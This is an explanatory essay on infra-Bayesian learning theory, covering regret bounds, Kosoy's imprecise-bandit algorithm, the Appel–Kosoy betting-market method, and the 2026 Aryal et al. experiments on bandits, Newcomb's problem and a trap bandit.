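An agent that maximises V learns any learnable countable class of laws if the prior gives every law in it a positive weight. Maximising V is equivalent to minimising the weighted average of the regrets, because the best possible result under each law doesn't depend on what the agent does. Since the class is learnable, some way of acting makes the regret per round under every law tend to zero, and therefore the weighted average as well. The agent that maximises V has a weighted average at least as low. Its regret per round under any one law is at most that average divided by the law's weight, so it also tends to zero.

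Dividing by the weight means that improbable laws can take longer to learn. Under a law with weight 0.01, the regret may be up to 100 times the weighted average. Kosoy considers this reasonable, since agents usually give low weights to complex laws, which can be expected to take longer to learn.

### Why Murphy doesn't always send a meteor

*A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* describes Murphy as a malevolent deity who wants to maximize the agent's loss over its lifetime. Many people object that this deity could always send a meteor or give the agent a stroke within seconds, and that nobody should plan around those possibilities.

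An example with two laws shows how the theory handles this. The first law describes ordinary life, with all its uncertainty but no meteors, and the second allows anything to happen. The agent can live normally or move into a bunker, which is slightly worse on an ordinary day but offers some protection.

| | Normal life | Bunker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law, weight 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| "Anything may happen", weight 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 |
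| Weighted sum of worst cases | **0.891** | 0.8762 |
| Worst case over everything possible | 0 | **0.5** |

Murphy sends the meteor only within the second law, which has a weight of 0.01, so the agent lives normally. The agent would move into the bunker under maximin over everything possible, which is the rule attributed to the theory in the objection.

The result depends on the numbers. The agent would prefer the bunker if the second law had a weight above about 0.038. If the bunker gave no protection from meteors, the agent would get 0 under the second law either way, so it would live normally at any weight below 1.

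Kosoy replies to the charge of paranoia that infra-Bayesianism assumes the worst only about what the agent cannot know. A law can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and an agent that learns such a law will plan accordingly. This answers the charge, but it relies on the weight of 0.01 to protect the agent from absurd caution. That weight is an ordinary probability, and the worst-case rule doesn't help in choosing it.

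Learning can't determine the weight in this example either, because the meteor is a trap. Living normally even once may lose the agent everything under the second law, but staying in the bunker forever gives it a regret of 0.02 a round under the first. The two laws together are therefore not learnable, and the agent's choice depends entirely on its prior.

### Imprecise bandits

An agent can easily learn about two suppliers, but it can't try every option when there are infinitely many. Kosoy studied this case in her master's thesis. One example is a town with three roads and traffic lights. People living in A take one road to the beach and another to the cinema, and a third road, from D to E, crosses both. Every day the agent sets the length of the red and green lights at the two junctions, then counts the trips. It wants to minimise the time drivers spend waiting at red lights.

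The expected number of trips from D to E and the expected total number of trips from A are both constant, but the agent knows neither. It also cannot predict how the residents of A divide their trips between beach and cinema. This split may depend on the weather, the films and the lights themselves, which the residents know in advance, and it may change abruptly when a light's length passes some threshold. A hypothesis specifies the two constants but not the split.

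If a light is red for r seconds and green for g, a driver has to stop with probability r/(r + g) and then waits r/2 seconds on average, so the expected wait is r²/(2(r + g)). If both junctions have the same settings, how the residents divide their trips makes no difference, and identical settings also give the best worst case. The agent therefore only has to learn the two constants. Suppose trips from A run at 0.1 of the maximum, trips from D to E run at 0.6, and no light may last less than 20 seconds. The best worst-case setting then gives the residents 20 seconds of green and about 52 of red.

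Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB ("imprecise UCB"), extends UCB from arms to hypotheses.

1. Start with every hypothesis in the class as a candidate.
2. Find the candidate with the highest value, and pull the arm that is best under it.
3. Keep pulling that arm and averaging the outcomes until the average is precise enough to narrow the set of candidates substantially.
4. Remove the candidates that don't fit the average, and return to step 2.

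The true hypothesis almost certainly remains among the candidates, so the payoff guaranteed under the chosen hypothesis is at least as high as under the true one. If the outcomes match that guarantee, the agent earns enough, as the shop did with the left supplier. If they don't, the agent removes a good part of the candidates, which can happen only a limited number of times.

The expected regret over N rounds is at most of the order

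R · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N / S

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with N in this way. D_Z is the dimension of the space that describes the hypotheses, and D_W is the number of independent conditions that a hypothesis places on the expected outcome. R measures the scale of the hypotheses' parameters. S depends on the angle at which a hypothesis's set of permitted outcomes meets the boundary of what is possible at all. When the angle is small, a slight error in the estimated parameters can shift the worst case a long way, and the bound is weaker. The number of arms doesn't appear, because the algorithm only ever pulls arms that are best under some hypothesis.

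In the other main example in the thesis, a doctor adjusts the doses of several medicines each month for a patient with three symptoms, A, B and C. Studies have shown how the doses affect symptom A, apart from one number that varies between patients. The same is true of symptom C, once the doctor knows whether A and B are present. Nobody understands symptom B, which may depend on the patient's whole history. Here S is 1 and R is at most 12. Regret again grows roughly with √N, so after four times as many months, the average shortfall is about half as large.

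Regret can be much smaller when the hypotheses are easy to tell apart. Suppose that whenever the best arm under an overoptimistic hypothesis is the wrong one, the outcomes that hypothesis permits for the arm are at least some fixed distance from those the true hypothesis permits. Regret then grows only logarithmically with N.

These results require every hypothesis to consist of equations about expected outcomes, such as "the trips from A add up to this number on average". They don't cover inequalities such as "on time with a probability of at least 0.6", and Kosoy reports that classes of inequalities about the reward alone often have poor regret bounds. Feedback beyond the reward is also useful, because if the agent sees only its reward, an equation about the average reward either fixes that average, as in an ordinary bandit, or doesn't constrain it. Kosoy shows that hypotheses can still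 partly constrain the average reward if their equations also involve the average of the reward's square or of higher powers.

### A general theory of regret for laws

Appel and Kosoy drop the restriction to equations and ask which classes of laws are learnable. They have in mind agents such as a household robot, which can model the movement of objects fairly well with fixed probabilities but needs sets of probabilities to model the behaviour of people.

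In each round, one part of their algorithm forecasts what each action would lead to. Another part then finds the laws that could nearly have produced this forecast, and picks a random mixture of actions that keeps the expected regret low under all of them. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how low it can keep that regret. The class is learnable if good forecasts are available and the coefficient shrinks fast enough as they improve, but no algorithm can learn the class if the coefficient shrinks too slowly. Their upper and lower bounds don't match, but they are close enough to separate these two cases.

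Good forecasts are harder to define for laws than for single distributions. If a law allows many distributions, a forecast can be consistent with the law and still be wrong about the world. Appel and Kosoy give the example of an arm that always pays 0.8, where a true law specifies only that it pays at least 0.7. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with this law, but an agent that relies on the forecast will receive less than it expects in every round.

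They solve this with an imaginary betting market. Each law has a bettor, who bets against the market's forecast whenever the law excludes it. One further bettor, a pessimist, always bets that the reward will be lower than the forecast. The algorithm sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a true law kept excluding the forecasts, its bettor would win steadily and end up with more than all the money in the market, which is impossible. For the same reason the forecasts can't remain too optimistic for long, or the pessimist would win everything. With 1,000 laws, there is a 99 per cent chance that the forecasts' total error relative to a true law stays below about 12, however many rounds there are. (Each round's error is a squared distance between 0 and 1.)

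For the linear hypotheses of Kosoy's thesis, the new method makes the bound grow with the dimension D_Z instead of its square. It also covers robust Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is an environment with a visible state, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In the robust version, every state and action has a set of such distributions, and nature may pick any of them each time. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, the regret is at most of the order

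H · √(S³ · A · T)

again apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3). After a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, so the new bound is much better for long runs. It grows faster with the number of states, however. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one could have regret that grows with √T. For an approach that started from the limits on what an agent can compute, this is an important gap.

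### Who moves when, and what counts as regret

Several older theories also let nature choose against the agent. They differ in what nature knows when it chooses and in the benchmark they use for regret.

| Setting | What nature does in each round | What regret compares the agent with |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic bandit | Draws from the arm's fixed distribution | The arm with the highest expected reward |
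| Adversarial bandit | Sets the rewards of all arms before seeing the agent's current choice | The best single arm, given the rewards that nature set |
| Repeated zero-sum game | Moves at the same time as the agent | The value of the game |
| Robust Markov decision process | Sees the state and action, then picks a distribution from their set | The policy with the best worst case |
| Imprecise bandit | Sees the arm, then picks a distribution from its set | The arm with the best worst case |

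The standard for adversarial bandits can be more demanding than the infra-Bayesian one. If the left supplier is on time 80 per cent of the time, the best single arm earns at least 0.8 a day, while law L guarantees only 0.6. Kosoy accepts that the worst-case standard is weaker, and grants that the older algorithms are adequate when there are few arms. But their regret grows with √(kN), so with infinitely many arms they need further assumptions, such as that each day's reward is a linear function of the arm. Drivers who change their habits abruptly would violate the linearity assumption. Kosoy assumes only that the set of possible outcomes varies with the arm in a regular way.

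Comparing the agent with the best single arm also takes nature's moves as given. The comparison scores each arm on the rewards nature actually set, even though nature might have set different ones if the agent had pulled that arm from the beginning. In some robust Markov decision processes this standard is unattainable, because the regret must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Appel and Kosoy give this as a reason for measuring regret against the best worst case.

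In a zero-sum game, one player gains what the other loses. In the table's version, the game is repeated and the agent has to learn the payoffs. Kosoy shows that this is a special case of the imprecise bandit, in which an arm is the set of probabilities with which the agent will draw its move, rather than a single move. Nature sees these probabilities but not the draw, so the game assumes a trustworthy randomising device, as in the coin problem with the sure 0.4. In the general imprecise bandit, nature sees whatever the agent picks.

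Most work on robust Markov decision processes aims to train an agent in a simulator so that it will still do well when the real world differs slightly. The sets contain all distributions within some distance of the simulator's, and the researchers assume that the simulator is accurate and that they know the sets. Appel and Kosoy instead let the agent learn the sets while it acts in the real environment. Aryal and colleagues add that a robust Markov decision process usually doesn't depend on the agent's policy, whereas infra-Bayesian hypotheses can describe a predictor such as Omega.

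### Is this realizability again?

Infra-Bayesianism began as an alternative to assuming that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. But its guarantee holds only if the true environment is consistent with one of the agent's laws, and critics have asked whether this is the same assumption in another form.

Kosoy replies that a law need only be a coarse description of the truth. Even if the agent can't come close to representing the exact world, its class may still contain a law that is true of the world and worth knowing. To build a prior, Kosoy suggests starting with a distribution that favours simple hypotheses, as Bayesian theorists often do. Nobody could compute with this distribution, so each hypothesis is then replaced with a law that is less specific but easy enough to compute. The agent assumes that the world has some simple properties it can use, rather than that the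 world itself is simple.

This is a much weaker assumption than realizability. In Kosoy's example of the string in which every second bit is 0, a very short law is true even if no computable hypothesis predicts the other bits. However, the strength of the guarantee depends on the law. "Anything may happen" is true of every world, but it guarantees nothing in the shop's problem. To get a useful guarantee, the agent needs a law that is loose enough to be true, specific enough to have a high value, and part of a class it can learn. The theorems don't establish how often such a law is available in the real world, which is an empirical question. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the general guarantees so far are "pretty weak", but allows that the theory may be a step towards better ones.

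The theorems give no guarantee if no law in the class is true, even when a law is only slightly wrong. Suppose the left supplier is on time every second day and the right supplier never is. Both of the shop's laws are false. The shop starts with the left supplier, sees that its on-time rate is below 0.6, and switches to the right supplier for good. It earns nothing from then on, although it could have averaged 0.5 a day. Kosoy's algorithm can fail similarly, since it may remove every hypothesis and have none left to act on. The shop would have been safe if its class had also included the law that the left supplier is on time with a probability of at least 0.5 over any two days, but someone would have had to think of that law beforehand.

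## Bandits with a trap: the 2026 experiments

The learning results so far are theorems, and the most general algorithm behind them isn't computationally efficient. Aryal and colleagues wrote a small working agent, which they present as the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so every round offers the same choice. *Finding the Frame*, an RLC workshop on the foundations of reinforcement learning in Montréal in August 2026, accepted the paper after double-blind review.

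### How the agent works

An infradistribution usually contains infinitely many a-measures, but the program stores only the corners that can determine a minimum. For example, an agent might pull one of two arms once, knowing only an interval for each arm's probability of giving a reward. The possible pairs of probabilities form a rectangle, which the program can represent by its four corners.

A programmer builds the agent's starting belief by combining single a-measures through weighted (classical) and unweighted (Knightian) mixtures. Weighted mixtures can require a lot of computation. An unweighted mixture of ten sets with two corners each pools them and has at most 20 corners, but a weighted mixture averages one member from every set in every possible combination, which can produce 2^10 = 1,024 corners. This is probably one reason the program works only with small hypothesis spaces.

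In each round, the agent goes through three steps.

1. For every policy on a finite list, it computes the lowest expected reward over the stored a-measures. The policies may be random, so in Newcomb's problem the list contains different probabilities of one-boxing.
2. It picks the policy with the highest such value and draws an action from it. The environment receives both the action and the policy, so a simulated predictor can react to the policy itself.
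3. It updates its a-measures on the outcome, keeping the value of the excluded branches.

In a bandit whose arms pay 1 or nothing, the agent only has to remember how often it has pulled each arm and how often the arm has paid. Suppose a measure gives weight c_i to the possibility that an arm pays with probability p_i. The measure then gives any particular sequence of N pulls with R rewards the probability

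Σ_i c_i · p_i^R · (1 − p_i)^(N−R)

If an arm's reward probability is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7 and the first pull gives a reward, the weights on those two values become 0.3 and 0.7. The chance of another reward rises from 0.5 to 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, just as under Bayes' rule.

With only one a-measure, an infra-Bayesian agent should behave exactly like a Bayesian, because there is nothing to take a minimum over. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four two-armed bandits, giving the infra-Bayesian and Bayesian agents the same hypotheses, uniform prior and random seeds. Their regret and choices were identical. This follows from the mathematics, so the result is evidence that the code is correct.

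### Payoff chances known only within limits

In the second experiment, an unknown mechanism resets the arms' chances of paying before every pull. The first arm's chance is always between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second arm's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and pulls the second arm every time, even if the first arm has paid better for a long time, because the mechanism could change at any moment.

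A Bayesian agent needs a prior over the pairs of chances. Aryal and colleagues used Bayesian agents that were certain of one corner of the permitted range. An agent certain that the chances are 0.7 and 0.4 always pulls the first arm. If they are really 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 a round compared with the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent loses at most 0.3 a round, when the chances are 0.7 and 0.4.

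This is weak evidence against Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent certain of any of the other three corners chooses the second arm, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that one with a uniform prior over the whole range does too. They argue that a Bayesian needs a prior that the intervals don't determine, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent can act on the intervals alone.

The agent also doesn't minimise worst-case regret, because it maximises its guaranteed reward. If the mechanism cannot predict a random draw, an agent that pulls the second arm with probability 5/8 has a regret of at most 0.1875 a round, but its guaranteed reward is 0.3625, compared with 0.4 for the agent that maximises it.

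The paper compares its agent only with the Bayesian ones. An algorithm for adversarial bandits would have been a stronger comparison. Since the mechanism sets both chances before each pull, such an algorithm's average reward eventually comes close to that of the best single arm. The second arm averages at least 0.4, so the algorithm would approach the infra-Bayesian guarantee and also benefit from the first arm if that arm kept giving higher rewards.

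### Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor

The third experiment uses smaller prizes than the usual version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box holds 1, and the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing and nothing otherwise. The agent one-boxes with probability p. A predictor with accuracy α reads p from the agent's policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

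The opaque box adds 10q to the expected reward whatever the agent then draws, and the transparent box adds 1 whenever the agent takes both. The expected reward is therefore

10q + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

This increases with p if α is above 0.55. The best policy is to always one-box above that accuracy, which earns 10α, and to always two-box below it, which earns 11 − 10α. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy on both sides of the threshold.

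The agent had nothing to learn, because its model already included the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Each policy therefore had a single expected reward, so neither Murphy nor Nirvana affected the choice. Aryal and colleagues note that an evidential agent also one-boxes here, but argue that it does so for the wrong reason and can fail in similar problems. This experiment can't distinguish the two agents, but XOR blackmail could, because the evidential agent pays and the infra-Bayesian agent refuses.

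Aryal and colleagues report that the same program also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus, where a traveller picks one of two cities and Death waits in the city it expects the traveller to choose. Death is a perfect predictor of the kind described above, so it knows how often the traveller picks each city but cannot foresee a particular random choice. A traveller who tosses a fair coin therefore escapes half the time, while one who always goes to the same city never escapes.

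The paper's case against ordinary learning agents in such problems rests on a 2021 theorem by James Bell and colleagues. Agents that learn a value for each action can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one that is still best once the predictor expects it. In this version of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays 1 more than taking one, whatever the prediction, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. The experiment compares the infra-Bayesian agent with the calculated optimum, not with a learner of this kind.

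### The trap

In the fourth experiment, the infra-Bayesian agent has something to learn. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world every pull of the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a catastrophe, with a reward of −1,000.

All agents start with even odds on which arm gives more reward. The Bayesian agents also assign a probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent treats the safe and risky worlds as a Knightian mixture. Some Bayesian agents are greedy, meaning they pull the arm with the highest expected reward. Others use Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random according to their current probabilities and acting as if it were true.

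| Risky worlds | Agent | Its initial probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
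| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Regret here is the expected loss compared with an agent who knows the true world, so pulling the trap adds the same amount of regret whether or not a catastrophe follows.

Readers have to infer the length of a run and the chance of a catastrophe from these figures. In a safe world, each pull of the poorer arm adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 40 suggests runs of 100 pulls. In a mostly risky setting, the highest regret is 960, or 9.6 a pull. If each pull of the trap has a chance c of catastrophe, its expected reward is 0.7 − 1,000c, which is 1,000c − 0.4 below that of the other arm. The difference is 9.6 if c = 0.01. The catastrophe rates fit these estimates. An agent that kept pulling the trap until its first catastrophe would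 have one within 100 pulls in 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent, of runs. The greedy Bayesian that thought risk unlikely had one in 65 per cent.

A median regret of 9.6 thus corresponds to a single pull of the trap. Even a cautious agent can't always avoid that, since it doesn't know at first which arm is dangerous. It has to look for the arm that pays less, so each reward it receives is a reason to try the other arm. This search can take a while, and at the 95th percentile the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trap 15 times.

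### When expected utility avoids the trap too

The greedy Bayesian who put the probability of a risky world at 99 per cent did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. A much lower probability would have been enough. For an agent that knows which arm pays better and gives a risky world probability r, that arm has an expected reward of

0.7 − 1,000 × 0.01 × r = 0.7 − 10r

This is below the other arm's 0.3 if r is above 0.04. So if the inferred chance of a catastrophe is right, a greedy Bayesian avoids the trap once it assigns more than a 4 per cent probability to a risky world.

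The threshold is slightly higher for a Bayesian that plans all 100 pulls in advance. It could pull the better-paying arm until a catastrophe and then switch. In a risky world, it would pull that arm about 63 times on average, with a regret of about 609. Avoiding the arm from the start gives a regret of 40 in a safe world. If r is the probability of a risky world, the two plans are equally good when 609r = 40(1 − r), or when r is about 6 per cent.

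A Bayesian who had no idea whether the world was risky and gave it even odds would therefore avoid the trap too. The Bayesians that did badly started with a 1 per cent probability that the world was risky, in a setting where 99 per cent of worlds were. Their failure shows how harmful it can be to underestimate the chance of a large loss, but it is little evidence about Bayesians with vaguer priors.

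The infra-Bayesian agent has the advantage of not needing an accurate probability that the world is risky. Once it knows which arm gives the higher reward, it avoids that arm however unlikely a risky world is, as long as each pull in such a world has a more than 0.04 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. But someone still has to include the risky world in the agent's set of possible worlds, or it would pull the trap as readily as the misinformed Bayesians.

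### The price of caution

When only 1 per cent of worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a greedy Bayesian with the right probability. In a typical run it pulls the poorer arm 99 times out of 100 and collects about 30, when it could have had 70.

The median and the 95th percentile make the Bayesian agent look better than it is, because the risky worlds are too rare to affect either figure. When regret is averaged over all worlds, a regret of about 609 in one world out of a hundred adds roughly 6 to the Bayesian agent's average, bringing it to about 7. The infra-Bayesian agent's average is still higher, at just under 40, so its caution adds about a third of a unit of regret per pull.

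In return, the agent limits its losses if the world is risky. Over 100 pulls this is a reasonable trade for someone who can't say how likely that is. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret in a safe world is about 40, while an agent that pulls the better-paying arm until its first catastrophe has an expected regret of 609 in a risky world. The trade gets worse over a longer run. The second agent pulls the trap 100 times on average in a risky world, so its expected regret there never exceeds 960, apart from what it loses while finding out which arm pays better. The infra-Bayesian agent loses 0.4 a round in a safe world for as long as it plays, so its regret passes 960 after 2,400 pulls.

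An agent can learn from falling into this trap because it survives the catastrophe and knows afterwards which arm to avoid. The experiment doesn't address how to act when a mistake may be irreversible, which *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes as an open question in both classical and infra-Bayesian theory.

Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds. This doesn't contradict the slower growth that Kosoy proved for imprecise bandits, because Kosoy compares the agent with the best reward it could have guaranteed. In the trap bandit, the most an agent can guarantee is 0.3 a round, which it earns by always pulling the poorer arm. An agent that does this has no regret by Kosoy's standard, even if the world is safe and it could have earned 0.7 a round.

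Much of the lost reward also comes from pooling the safe and risky worlds into one hypothesis, which infra-Bayesian theory doesn't require. The agent could treat them as two laws and judge each policy by its greatest regret over the two, which is one of the options Kosoy allows. In a long enough run, it would then try the arm with the higher reward. If it instead gave the two laws weights, it would be an ordinary Bayesian, because neither law contains any further Knightian uncertainty.

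The experiments also leave the infra-Bayesian update largely untested. None compares the agent with one that conditions every distribution separately, and none uses a problem like the urn with a hint, where the value of an excluded branch decides whether the agent keeps to its plan. Such a test needs an agent that plans over several steps, which Aryal and colleagues list as future work, along with continuous states and larger hypothesis classes. They say some of this work has begun.
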